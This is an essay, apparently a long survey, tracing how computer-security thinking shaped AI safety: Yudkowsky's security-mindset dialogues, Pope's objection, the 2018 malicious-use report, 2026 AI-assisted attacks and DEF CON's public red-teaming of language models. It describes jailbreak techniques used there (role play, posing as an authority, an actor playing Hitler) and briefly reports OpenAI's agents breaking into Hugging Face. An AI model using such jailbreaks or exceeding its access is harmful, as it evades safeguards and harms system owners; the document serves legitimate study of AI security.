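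Coral's solution is to store a *one-way hash* of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a scrambled value that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the whole file still has no password to type at the login prompt. Amber's design was safe only if nobody could read certain parts of the disk, an assumption Coral's does not need. Coral would still protect the file in case the hash has a secret flaw, and would add a random value, a *salt*, to each password before hashing it to help protect weak passwords.

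Yudkowsky also discussed failures that look harmless, using a story from the computer scientist Ed Felten's response to Schneier's column, Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. Companies had been sending automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. A clever company might have foreseen this, but Felten preferred to avoid even failures that seem harmless, since that also protects people who would not foresee the harm.

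As an exercise, Coral tells Amber to write down the facts that make a system safe, without words like "enough" that assume the desired result. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, making it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Together, these imply that an attacker's chance of success is about one in 1,100. To support the second claim, Coral assumes one guess a second on each connection, fewer than 300,000 connections and less than a month of trying, which comes to about 780 billion guesses. These limits apply only at the login prompt. A thief with a copy of the hashed password file can test guesses on another computer, and at a billion a second would get through a trillion in under 17 minutes. Coral's list omits this case, but writing down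 the assumptions lets a reader notice the omission, which is presumably the purpose of the exercise.

Yudkowsky wanted to treat AGI the same way. He was once discussing how to stop a system from improving itself too far overnight, with nobody watching, when the other person doubted that any system could improve so fast. Yudkowsky replied that a safe design should not depend on whether one could. The system should measure its own improvement and, if it improves by more than a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked it. It should also use only methods that an operator has already approved, so that nobody has to notice trouble and say "no" in time.

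Amber objects more than once that Coral's ideas are merely cleverer than hers, and some readers have made the same objection. Coral admits the boundary is fuzzy. Yudkowsky came up with the two-part division himself, although Felten's advice shows that security practitioners already valued designs that do not depend on foresight.

### Who has to have it

The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about organisations. Amber has invested in a company whose drones will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once a prototype works. When Amber worries that someone might trick the drones into handing over money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to do that.

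Coral considers the project hopeless. Coral argues that a company cannot add security at the end, because an attacker can reach every exposed part and, through it, every part connected to it. An adviser appointed by the investors would lose too many arguments, so the person with the security mindset needs at least the standing of a co-founder. Coral optimistically estimates that security adds at least two years or 50 per cent to a project's development time, whichever is less. The "logistic curve" of the title refers to how the value of an improvement depends on the starting odds. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice that makes them five times better leaves them at 200,000 to 1, so the chance of success is still practically zero. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15 per cent chance to about 47 per cent.

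PayPal is an awkward case for Coral, who accepts that companies can fix faults as they appear if a failure would destroy nothing important, but not if their software handles money. PayPal handled money, and its founders had not expected fraud to be their problem. It survived its early losses and succeeded largely because it learned to fight fraud as it went along. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on AGI leaving less room for error than a payments company does, because nobody could repair its first serious failure.

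### Christiano's shared problems

In a 2016 post called *Security and AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that every alignment problem is also a security problem and vice versa, according to *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* (2023). An AI system that works in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable when somebody tampers with them. Christiano also expected an adversary to cause any serious failure deliberately before it arose naturally.

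On this view, the two fields already share some tasks, such as preventing attackers from provoking harmful outputs or extracting information. Christiano proposed using red teams for some of this work. A red team would get access to a trained system and try to construct a believable simulated situation in which it would fail catastrophically. The developers would add each situation that caused such a failure to the training material and repeat the process until the team found nothing more. This resembles the adversarial training that Mądry's group used on image classifiers, except that people do the searching. A team may also find nothing because it lacks skill, even if the system still has flaws. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that red teams do not catch all the flaws that users find after release.

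The attackers Christiano has in mind are people, so his claim does not require an AI system to behave like an attacker. The claim is weakest for failures that only a very capable system could produce, because human adversaries might not be able to cause those first.

### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky's claim goes further, and nobody in this group set it out step by step. It seems to run as follows:

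1. A capable optimiser, meaning a system that searches for whatever best achieves some goal, will consider inputs and plans that its designers did not foresee.
2. Such a search resembles an attack, because it finds rare failures that ordinary use would almost never reveal.
3. Security methods work against attackers because they cope with this kind of search, and not because attackers are human or hostile.
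4. Security methods therefore apply to capable AI systems.

The claim that AI systems would search so widely was a forecast in 2017. Image classifiers do not make plans, and some researchers doubted that anyone would build a system whose plans went badly wrong. In a debate, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi agreed that it would be easy to build a coffee-fetching machine that was not aligned with human values, but asked why anyone would do so. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* cites her as an example of the belief that developers will solve the security problems in the normal course of making AI useful, which is much like what Mr Topaz believes about his drones.

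The comparison with an attack is easier to defend, and Yudkowsky defends it with arithmetic. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would take something like 10²²⁹¹ seconds to find the first failure, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. But someone who understands the program may find a bad input quickly. When Amber concludes that the difficulty lies in facing a cleverer enemy, Coral corrects her, saying that it comes from anything that selects for unusual outcomes, whether or not it is an enemy. Carlini and his colleagues later gave a similar reason for testing the worst case even when nobody is attacking.

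The argument is weakest where it moves from the resemblance between AI safety and security to a method for AI safety. Coral can remove an assumption from the password system because cryptographers had already invented one-way hashes. Nobody has an equivalent for the goals of a trained neural network. Yudkowsky tried to state which networks a training process could and could not produce, but admitted that his statement still assumed too much of the result he wanted. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* mentions seL4, an operating-system core with a mathematical proof of security that holds however intelligent the attacker is. Such a proof could help confine an AI system, but it would not establish what the system's goals are.

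Security practitioners also have a rule that people who raise alarms should show a working attack, known as a proof of concept, or go away. A blogger called lc recommended this rule to alignment researchers in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, arguing that people who predict change get too much credit because changes are easier to remember than all the times when nothing happened. The rule is a fair answer to someone who alleges a particular flaw, but not to someone who merely doubts a designer's claim that there are none. Cryptographers themselves held a conference on resisting quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration of quantum code-breaking had only factored 15 into 3 and 5.

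### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope (2023), an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom from AI at about 5 per cent, rejected the analogy with computer security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a reply to a podcast interview. In computer security, an intelligent opponent looks for flaws in a design and exploits them. Pope argued that training involves no such opponent, because it adjusts a model by fixed mathematical rules. He agreed that a badly misaligned AI would be an opponent, but it cannot interfere with researchers' decisions about how to train it, because it does not exist yet. He thought they should aim to avoid creating a hostile system, and that a method able to withstand every hostile intelligence was probably impossible. He also imagined a parenting book on how to *prove* that your children will have exactly the goals you intend, and thought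 that following it would be a terrible way to raise them.

Some readers replied that training searches a vast range of possible programs for one that scores well, and that the researchers' choice of score and data determines whether the result is an adversary. On this view, researchers have to ask before training what other programs might score well, which is a security question even if no adversary exists yet.

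Both sides are partly right. An attacker looks for failures, while training selects only for a better score. Training does not tend to favour a flaw in the model unless that flaw improves the score. But if the scoring is flawed, so that some unwanted behaviour earns more than the intended one, training will push the model towards that behaviour as persistently as any attacker would. Bur's question-answering machine fails in this way. Designers of training methods therefore have good reason to be suspicious of their measure of success, and less reason to treat every other part of the process as hostile.

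The parenting comparison is less convincing, because parents do not design a child's basic drives, and for years the child cannot outwit them. Pope would answer that AI systems also start out similar to us, because they learn from human writing and most easily pick up the goals that many people pursue in that writing.

Breaking things teaches security practitioners a lot because they can usually tell whether something is broken. When Carlini's group reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero, anyone could run the attack and check. Pope's other complaint was that alignment researchers mostly lack such a test. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness and value it above all else. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's scheme would work, but said Yudkowsky's objection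 did not refute it, because the objection relied on hard-to-test beliefs about powerful minds.

Pope acknowledged that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating hostile AI systems but thinks it much harder, and an analogy with computer security cannot settle how hard it is. *AI safety mindset*, a reference page on MIRI's approach, likewise describes the task as configuring a smarter-than-human AI so that it does *not* become adversarial, and a passage quoted in a comment on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* treats "niceness" as the first line of defence.

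### Finished models as insiders

Pope's objection is about training a model's values. It does little to weaken a narrower use of the analogy, which concerns what a finished model can access, because Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an opponent.

A company that gives a model access to its files and accounts can treat the model as an *insider*, someone with legitimate access, like a curious payroll clerk with a valid password. Companies limit what such a clerk can open and record what the clerk does, without assuming that the clerk is a criminal. The limits follow a principle that security practitioners call *least privilege*, which means giving each person or program only the access its legitimate task requires. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* counts this principle among the security ideas useful for thinking about AI safety.

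Other controls on insiders rely on how people behave, and may work less well on models. A bank may require two employees to approve a large payment because two employees seldom make the same mistake at the same time. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake, much as a thief who can read one of Amber's seven keys can probably read them all. A stop button works only if someone is watching and reacts in time, and Yudkowsky advised against relying on that in his first dialogue. He wanted the system to wait for an operator's approval before doing anything new.

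## The report on malicious uses of AI, 2017–2018

In February 2017 a group met in Oxford to discuss how people such as criminals, terrorists and oppressive governments might use AI to cause harm, whereas Yudkowsky had worried about AI systems causing harm that nobody intended. A year later Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a 100-page report by 26 authors from 14 institutions, as Cussins noted in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (2018). One of the report's main proposals was that AI researchers should adopt working methods from computer security.

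### The workshop and the authors

Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired the workshop "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". On the first day, experts gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and the participants split into groups to think up attacks and then defences. A smaller group returned the next day, agreed that somebody should write a research agenda, and voted on which protective measures looked useful and feasible.

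The list of 36 participants includes Ross Anderson, who wrote *Security Engineering*, and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson, the Endgame data scientists who had trained a program to disguise malware, are not on it. They probably joined during the writing, when Brundage and Avin sent a draft to more experts.

Eckersley, Filar and Hyrum Anderson had the clearest security backgrounds among the authors, and they were a small minority. Eleven authors came from the two institutes that ran the workshop. Three more, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, and two worked at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Most of the others were academics.

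The security practitioners mattered more than their number suggests, because in 2018 the only publicly known attacks using AI were experiments by security researchers. Filar, Anderson and a colleague had built a program that generated domain names through which malware could contact its operators. Neither people nor software could tell these names from genuine ones. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a program that wrote tweets that tempted chosen users to click on a link. Brundage and colleagues relied on both examples. They also repeated EFF's complaint about two US laws, one against hacking and one that protects digital copyright. Critics said these laws put security researchers at legal risk and so left some systems less secure.

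### How AI changes the threats

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only techniques that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and only people or organisations that set out to undermine somebody's security. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety.

The report based its argument on a few general properties of AI. A trained system is often *efficient*, meaning that it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and *scalable*, meaning that adding computers or copies of the system gets more of the task done. New methods also spread quickly, because researchers publish their papers and often their code.

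*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* uses *spear phishing* as its main example of what it calls the expansion of existing threats, which needs no new kind of attack. In spear phishing, an attacker researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. Suppose that this takes a criminal an hour, worth £20, and that one victim in ten is fooled. The attack pays only if a fooled victim yields more than £200. If software can do the same work for 20 pence, the threshold falls to £2, and almost anyone is worth attacking. Criminals who lack the skill or do not speak the victim's language can also carry out these attacks.

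The report also predicted new threats. Some would involve tasks that people cannot do, such as steering every drone in a large swarm. Others would exploit weaknesses in the victims' own AI systems. If a single system controls many robots, one successful attack could make them all fail at once. The report also used the example of an altered stop sign, which Gilmer and colleagues criticised later that year.

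Finally, they expected the typical attack to become more effective and more precisely aimed, because AI would reduce attackers' need to choose between many crude attempts and a few careful ones. They also expected attacks to exploit flaws in AI more often and to be harder to trace, since someone who sends a machine to commit a murder doesn't have to be there.

The report applied this analysis to digital, physical and political security. In physical security, its authors expected defence to fall behind, because anyone could buy a drone but only places like airports could afford radar, nets and guards. In political security, they feared cheap surveillance, personalised propaganda and forged video, especially in authoritarian states. They thought protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

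### Jackie and the robot

The report illustrated its analysis with short pieces of fiction. In one, a woman called Jackie manages a CleanSecure robot, which recognises her company's employees and sounds an alarm at strangers. The manufacturer guarantees that nobody can hack the robot, because its kernel, like seL4, has a security proof.

Jackie keeps a model train on her desk. An AI system has worked out from her online profile and other public information that an advertisement for model trains would tempt her, and the attackers have paid a freelancer to build an attack around it. While the robot is updating its software, she sees the advertisement on Facebook and fills in a form to receive a brochure by email. The brochure contains malware. When she opens it, the robot signals for attention, so she logs back in to its control panel, and the malware sends her username and password to a criminal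 server. Somebody will soon buy these login details and use them to take over the robot.

In this story, the attackers use AI only to find out what Jackie would click on. A patient criminal could have done that by hand in 2018, but would hardly have bothered for the manager of one office robot. The proof about the kernel is still correct after the attack, but it assumes that no stranger has Jackie's password, and Coral would have made Amber write that assumption down.

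A second story describes WannaLaugh, a program that locks people's devices until they pay €300. Large companies first use neural networks to find and repair flaws in their own software. After a year or two, criminals adopt the same technique and add dozens of new exploits to WannaLaugh. Computers with up-to-date software mostly resist it, but it infects hundreds of millions of older phones, laptops and household gadgets.

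### Two fears and four recommendations

People at the workshop described two fears. One was that policymakers who did not understand the technology would write bad rules. The other was that AI researchers would avoid the subject, because a link with crime and weapons might damage their field's reputation, reduce its funding or bring regulation too early. If researchers kept silent, policymakers would learn less and be more likely to write bad rules, which would give researchers more reason to keep silent.

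The first two recommendations were meant to prevent this:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and limit malicious uses of AI. They should avoid measures that hold up research unless the benefits are worth it.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful use.
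3. The AI field should find out how more experienced fields, such as computer security, handle dual-use research, and adopt their best practices where they fit.
4. Everyone involved should bring more kinds of people into the discussion, including civil society, security experts, businesses and the general public.

The second recommendation requires the most from AI researchers. For policymakers, Brundage and colleagues drew a lesson from export controls on encryption. Like cryptography, AI consists of algorithms, runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses, so governments might be tempted to control its export in the same way. The authors thought this might well be a mistake.

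### What to borrow from computer security

The third recommendation led to a six-item research programme headed "Learning from and with the Cybersecurity Community". For most of the items, the authors listed questions they could not answer.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* called for developers to use red teams extensively, especially for critical systems, and to look for safety problems as well as security flaws. AI-assisted hacking and adversarial examples seemed the most suitable subjects. For AI-assisted hacking, it suggested exercises like DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge but with a wider range of attacks, including ones that deceive people, to find out how much skill each attack takes. It left open who should be responsible for such exercises, and whether AI systems can be attacked in so many ways that a red team would miss most of the serious flaws.

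**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists three properties worth proving about an AI system: that it achieves the goals specified for it, that an adversary cannot change those goals, and that there is a limit to how far adversarial inputs can deceive it. Many people at the workshop were sceptical because modern systems are so complicated. The first proof also requires somebody to state the goals precisely, which is often the hardest part. The report suggests that it is more realistic to verify components, such as the chips, or to check small regions of a classifier's inputs for adversarial examples.

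**Disclosure of AI vulnerabilities.** The report asked whether coordinated disclosure should also apply to AI systems. The custom assumes that the owner can repair a flaw while the finder waits. The report asked what "patching" would mean for a trained model, where a repair may reduce accuracy. It also asked whether people should presume that every AI system is vulnerable, in which case private warnings would achieve little, and whether governments or charities might pay bounties for flaws in free software when no company would.

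Researchers could try to predict which advances in AI would help attackers, and track AI progress in general more closely, to give defenders time to prepare.

Programmers already had security tools that tested their code for common weaknesses. The report described possible equivalents for machine learning that would generate adversarial inputs, analyse a classifier's errors, or detect attempts to copy a model by sending it thousands of questions.

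Since much of AI was moving to specialised chips, designers could build security features into them. A chip might release a copy of a trained model only if it deleted the original, keeping the number of copies the same. Other chips might restrict access or record what they had been used for. But secure processors cost considerably more than ordinary ones, and a dishonest manufacturer could build in a weakness. As far as the authors knew, nobody had yet made a secure processor for AI.

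Carlini and Wagner were already doing the first of these, and CleverHans, a free library of attacks on classifiers, was a start on the fifth. The report added a case for treating them all as part of ordinary AI development.

### Reception and the question of secrecy

The publicity was more alarming than the report. *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's statement accompanying publication, described a "clear and present danger". In the report, Brundage and colleagues wrote that they knew of no publicly documented attack using AI, though they added that such an attack might be hard to tell from ordinary automation. They also warned that some of their scenarios might not be technically possible within five years.

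Some journalists found the report rather speculative. Vice pointed out that AI systems still had trouble telling a turtle from a gun. It was presumably referring to a plastic turtle that Athalye and others had designed so that a classifier would label it a rifle. If so, the turtle was an example of the weaknesses the report warned about. TechRadar thought AI "should be embraced, not feared". *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), a blog post, made fun of the long list of eminent institutions and counted 38 pages on the threats. The chapter on how to respond to them is eight pages long, although a long appendix of questions follows.

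An article that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted compared the report's scenarios to the TV series *Black Mirror* and said that some AI research might need to be kept secret. The report did discuss whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results. It covered assessing the risks before publication, sharing some results only with trusted organisations, and what it called *central access*, in which customers use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. The provider can then limit how fast they use it and forbid certain purposes.

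But the report also stressed that openness lets researchers build on one another's work, and that any decision to restrict it should take the drawbacks into account. It warned companies against using the fear of misuse as an excuse to protect a commercial advantage, and asked anyone who adopted a restriction to explain it publicly. Some people at the workshop thought the concentration of power in a few organisations was the greatest danger from AI, and central access would add to that concentration.

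These safeguards depend on companies being honest about their motives, and outsiders can seldom check whether they are. The report also gave no test for deciding which results are too dangerous to publish, and listed the matter among its open questions. OpenAI's own statement, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), supported assessing risks before publication. A year later, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish GPT-2, and it withheld the full version.

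### The forecasts and the attacks of 2026

The report predicted that criminals would use AI "soon". It cited a survey in which 62 per cent of respondents at Black Hat, a security conference, expected AI attacks within twelve months. The survey forecast seems to have been too early. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public record that begins in 2023, lists 5 reported attacks for that year, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. In most of them AI only assisted a person, but the number in which it carried out part of the attack itself rose from none in 2024 to 13 in 2025 and 79 in 2026. These are counts of published reports, so some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder, and the compilers regard only about half of the cases as confirmed.

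On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers were using software that finds and exploits weaknesses largely by itself, faster and more cheaply than a person could. None of the weaknesses was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This closely fits the 2018 report's description of the expansion of existing threats.

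Matthews reported in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (2026) that Google had found a system resembling the one in the WannaLaugh story. The program, called exploit_agent, reads developers' software updates, works out which flaws they fix, and writes attacks on computers that have not yet installed them. As in the story, owners who keep their software up to date are much safer. The authors had also foreseen that small businesses, poorer countries and individuals would be the last to get good defences.

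The forecast that AI would bring new kinds of attack has less support. The NCSC's chief executive said in early November that the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). That may soon change. On 1 December, KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network in which the testers had planted no flaws. In 2016, by contrast, the winner of the Cyber Grand Challenge did poorly against human experts.

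The expectation that attacks would be hard to trace is difficult to judge. The NCSC found the new tools easy to detect, but detecting an attack does not reveal who is behind it. None of this evidence tests the forecasts about drones or propaganda.

The report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. AI is helping defenders find flaws, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel repaired more than a thousand in one month of 2026. Even so, David Chismon of the NCSC expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, because nobody could yet rely on automated defences. *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), the agency's advice to defenders, similarly says that they cannot use AI in the same way as attackers.

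The report's scope excludes one danger of 2026, AI agents that break into systems without anyone having told them to, because its 2018 definition of malicious use requires a person or organisation that intends harm. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in November that rogue AI agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). His warning came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

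Several of the recommendations became normal practice, though the report was only partly responsible. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests are a government version of the forecasting the report called for, and they depend on the cooperation between officials and technical experts that was its first recommendation. Central access became a standard way to sell AI, but it has not kept capable models away from criminals. The NCSC found attackers using cheap models that anyone can download, or buying access from illegal resellers. Some of their attack software had been written for red teams. Red-teaming spread from the laboratories to public events at the hacker conference DEF CON, and AI companies gradually set up ways for outsiders to report flaws.

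## The AI Village and public testing at DEF CON, from 2018

The mathematician Sven Cattell founded the AI Village at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2018, the same year that Brundage and colleagues called for red teams and a wider range of people in the debate. In 2023 the village and its partners invited the public to attack some of the best-known language models. Participants found thousands of failures, but companies had trouble using the findings because of their form. Cattell later said that "red team" had been the wrong name for the event.

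### The village and its early programmes

DEF CON takes place every summer in Las Vegas. *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (Goldman, 2024) called it the largest annual gathering of "ethical" hackers, and more than 30,000 people came that year. Much of the activity happens in "villages", areas where volunteers run talks, workshops and contests on a single subject. In the BioHacking Village, for example, manufacturers let hackers test their medical devices.

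Cattell had a doctorate in algebraic topology and later trained malware detectors at the software company Elastic. Most of the village's early members also built models to detect malware, intrusions or spam. They often complained that academic papers on attacking AI assumed unrealistic threat models. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2018. AI Village's stated mission is to teach people about the use and abuse of AI in security and privacy, and to get more people with "a hacker mindset" to assess machine-learning systems.

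The schedules published by AI Village (2021) show that the subject widened quickly. The 2019 programme had talks on detecting malware with deep learning, but also a panel on deepfakes, a tutorial on hacking facial recognition, and a talk on software that adds or removes signs of disease in medical scans. In 2020 Hyrum Anderson, a co-author of the malicious-use report, helped present a contest in evading malware detectors. In 2021 Schneier gave a talk called "The Coming AI Hackers", and Twitter offered a bounty for finding bias in one of its algorithms.

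The evasion contests attracted a strong but narrow group of entrants, because competitors had to understand both machine learning and reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does. Cattell wanted something that a hacker with no AI training could try.

### Persuading the companies

Cattell found it by accident in August 2022, when he set up two image generators on a demonstration table. Visitors enjoyed breaking them. If they asked for a picture much larger than those the models had been trained on, distant parts of it didn't fit together, and a hand might have eight fingers. Cattell also displayed a thousand generated "surgeons" beside a thousand generated "nurses" to show the models' bias. When a visitor repeated the experiment with the words "good nurses", one model produced indecent images. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, Cattell described this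 as typical of the biggest risk with generative AI, that an innocent request may produce something harmful.

Cattell began planning a public contest, the Generative Red Team (GRT). Beau Woods, who had built the medical-device laboratory, shared his notes on how to bring a wary industry to DEF CON. The planners soon switched from pictures to text because disturbing pictures upset people more than disturbing text. DEF CON's management hesitated because getting a model to produce hate speech would break the convention's code of conduct. They told Cattell to sign up some AI companies first.

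Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. People posted thousands of its failures online without warning the company, and lawyers and press officers at AI companies assumed the village would do the same. By the end of January 2023, no company was interested, and Cattell had decided to cancel the event.

Austin Carson, founder of SeedAI, an organisation that campaigns for wider access to AI, rescued the plan. He arranged a trial with 30 community-college students at the South by Southwest festival in March. Staff from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) saw it and offered support. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence later that year, took charge of designing the tasks. On 4 May the White House announced the event as President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of AI companies. According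 to Alan Mislove, an OSTP official, the office also gave technical help with the design, which followed the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

The companies agreed on the condition that the organisers hide which model was which and wait six months before disclosing flaws. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, Cattell called the agreements "more constraining than I'd like".

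### Fifty minutes with an unnamed model

Eight organisations supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. CyberScoop counted Microsoft as a ninth, though Cattell wrote that Microsoft joined for its AI red team's expertise. Scale AI, which prepares training data, provided the testing platform, and Google lent the laptops.

About 2,500 people were queuing when the doors opened. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from a board of 21 tasks, as in the "capture the flag" contests that hackers already knew. Anyone who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation to human graders and received points if it passed. These eight tasks show the range:

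| Task | What the participant had to make the model do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Reveal a hidden card number | 2,350 |
| Bad math | Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 |
| Network security | Add the participant to a company's list of administrators | 1,378 |
| Surveillance | Explain in detail how to watch someone secretly | 1,114 |
| Geographic misinformation | Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 |
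| Demographic negative biases | Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 |
| Multilingual inconsistencies | Do something harmful in another language that it does not do in English | 414 |
| Overcorrection | Treat similar questions about a majority and a minority group differently | 191 |

*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' presentation of the first data, counts 2,244 participants, who held 17,469 conversations and exchanged 164,208 messages with the models. Graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions. SeedAI had flown in 220 students from 18 states. Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, spent an hour trying the tasks. The three winners each received a graphics processor worth $4,500.

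Many of the successful attacks needed no code. Tillson Galloway, a doctoral student in network security, asked a model to play an actor who was playing Hitler in a musical, and it wrote a love song to the Holocaust. Another participant claimed to be a historian with a doctorate and insisted that the US First Amendment protected a "right to violence" until the model agreed. Andreas Haupt, a German speaker, found models more likely to state falsehoods as fact in German than in English. An 11-year-old got a model to give directions to a nonexistent volcano, while a security researcher with 20 years' experience of such contests often got stuck. One participant compared the work to social engineering, hackers' term for tricking people into giving up information or access.

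A fix for registration problems caused a security lapse at the event. DEF CON's crowded network kept losing data, which used up people's registration codes before their accounts were created. Scale's fix put email addresses and passwords into web addresses, and the organisers' logs recorded both. According to Cattell, the organisers promptly deleted the passwords, and Scale said it had cleaned its own logs too.

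### What the 2023 event found

Chowdhury, Cattell and three colleagues published their analysis in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its summary. They found that the best attacks were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Asking for a story or role play worked, as did speaking with authority. Because people chat with a language model and tell it about themselves, they may unintentionally push it towards a false answer that pleases them. They also looked for signs that models made hostile users more extreme. The models mostly matched the user's tone, which could still reinforce the user's views, and in a few cases they calmed the exchange.

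These observations are useful for understanding language models in general, but they do not show how safe any particular model was. The published conversations omit company names. Some companies supplied research models that had little safety training, while others supplied complete products with extra filters. Two of the five analysts worked for Cohere and Google, whose models were in the test, although the group described its analysis as independent.

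The totals also do not measure how often models fail. About 15 per cent of conversations ended in an accepted submission, but participants were trying to cause failures and could choose how. Nearly a third of all conversations were on the credit-card, arithmetic and administrator tasks, where success is easy to recognise. Participants held 275 conversations on the task about false information on citizens' rights, which could affect how somebody votes or defends a criminal charge.

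Judges had trouble grading the vaguer tasks. One participant got a model to say that doctors are more valuable than people in other professions. Some judges considered this a harmless remark about how useful the job is. Chowdhury thought it ranked people, because who becomes a doctor is not random. At a rehearsal at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, Cattell had found several submissions he could not grade because he lacked the cultural background.

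The organisers gave the companies the data and later released the conversations through Humane Intelligence, which used them in 2024 for a bounty programme on bias. It is unclear how much the companies fixed as a result. AI Village admitted in 2025 that the findings from its events were in formats "difficult for vendors to use at-scale".

### Attacking the description, 2024

The organisers changed the task a year later. At the second event, GRT2, participants tested a single model, OLMo, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes openly, together with a filter called WildGuard. They had to show that the system departed from its *model card*, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They then had to file a report, which a panel from the model's safety programme accepted or sent back.

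When AI Village announced the event, it explained that a language model's answers are partly random and no model is perfect, so its maker can dismiss any single bad answer as a fluke. According to OLMo's model card, the model would refuse at least 95 per cent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A model that refuses exactly 95 per cent will answer an average of five such questions in every hundred, but by chance it will answer ten or more in about 3 per cent of batches of a hundred. A hacker who tried 35 batches and reported only the worst would therefore probably seem to have shown that the model fell short of its stated rate. The organisers recorded every prompt and answer so that nobody could hide unsuccessful attempts.

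McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, who helped to run the event, call such a departure from the model's stated purpose a *flaw* in *To Err is AI* (2024), to distinguish it from a vulnerability. They give the example of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered, even though there was no attack.

Over two days 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. Most reports failed at the first check, usually because they showed a single example of a known kind of failure. The judges responded by paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. This brought in a large number of *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for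 them. One security engineer was annoyed when the judges at first refused his single prompts, and again when the $50 payments for jailbreaks ended. But the small payments in between had encouraged him, and he kept talking to the judges, learned to collect evidence and won $2,350.

The best report came from Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He too began with a jailbreak, then realised from an organiser's explanation that he was supposed to attack the model card. The card did not mention legal advice, so he posed as a lawyer and asked the model to summarise Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill", which does not exist. The model made up its contents. The judges asked for 20 different prompts with statistics. When he provided them, the judges added a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was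 no substitute for an expert.

This was a more concrete result than anything published from 2023, but it was modest because a warning tells users about the flaw without stopping the model from inventing laws. Shea-Blymyer himself doubted how much such percentages prove. For example, if a model refuses 95 per cent of toxic questions overall but only 90 per cent of those about left-handed people, it is unclear whether its card needs correcting. He also warned that companies could use statistics to mislead people about safety.

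### After 2024

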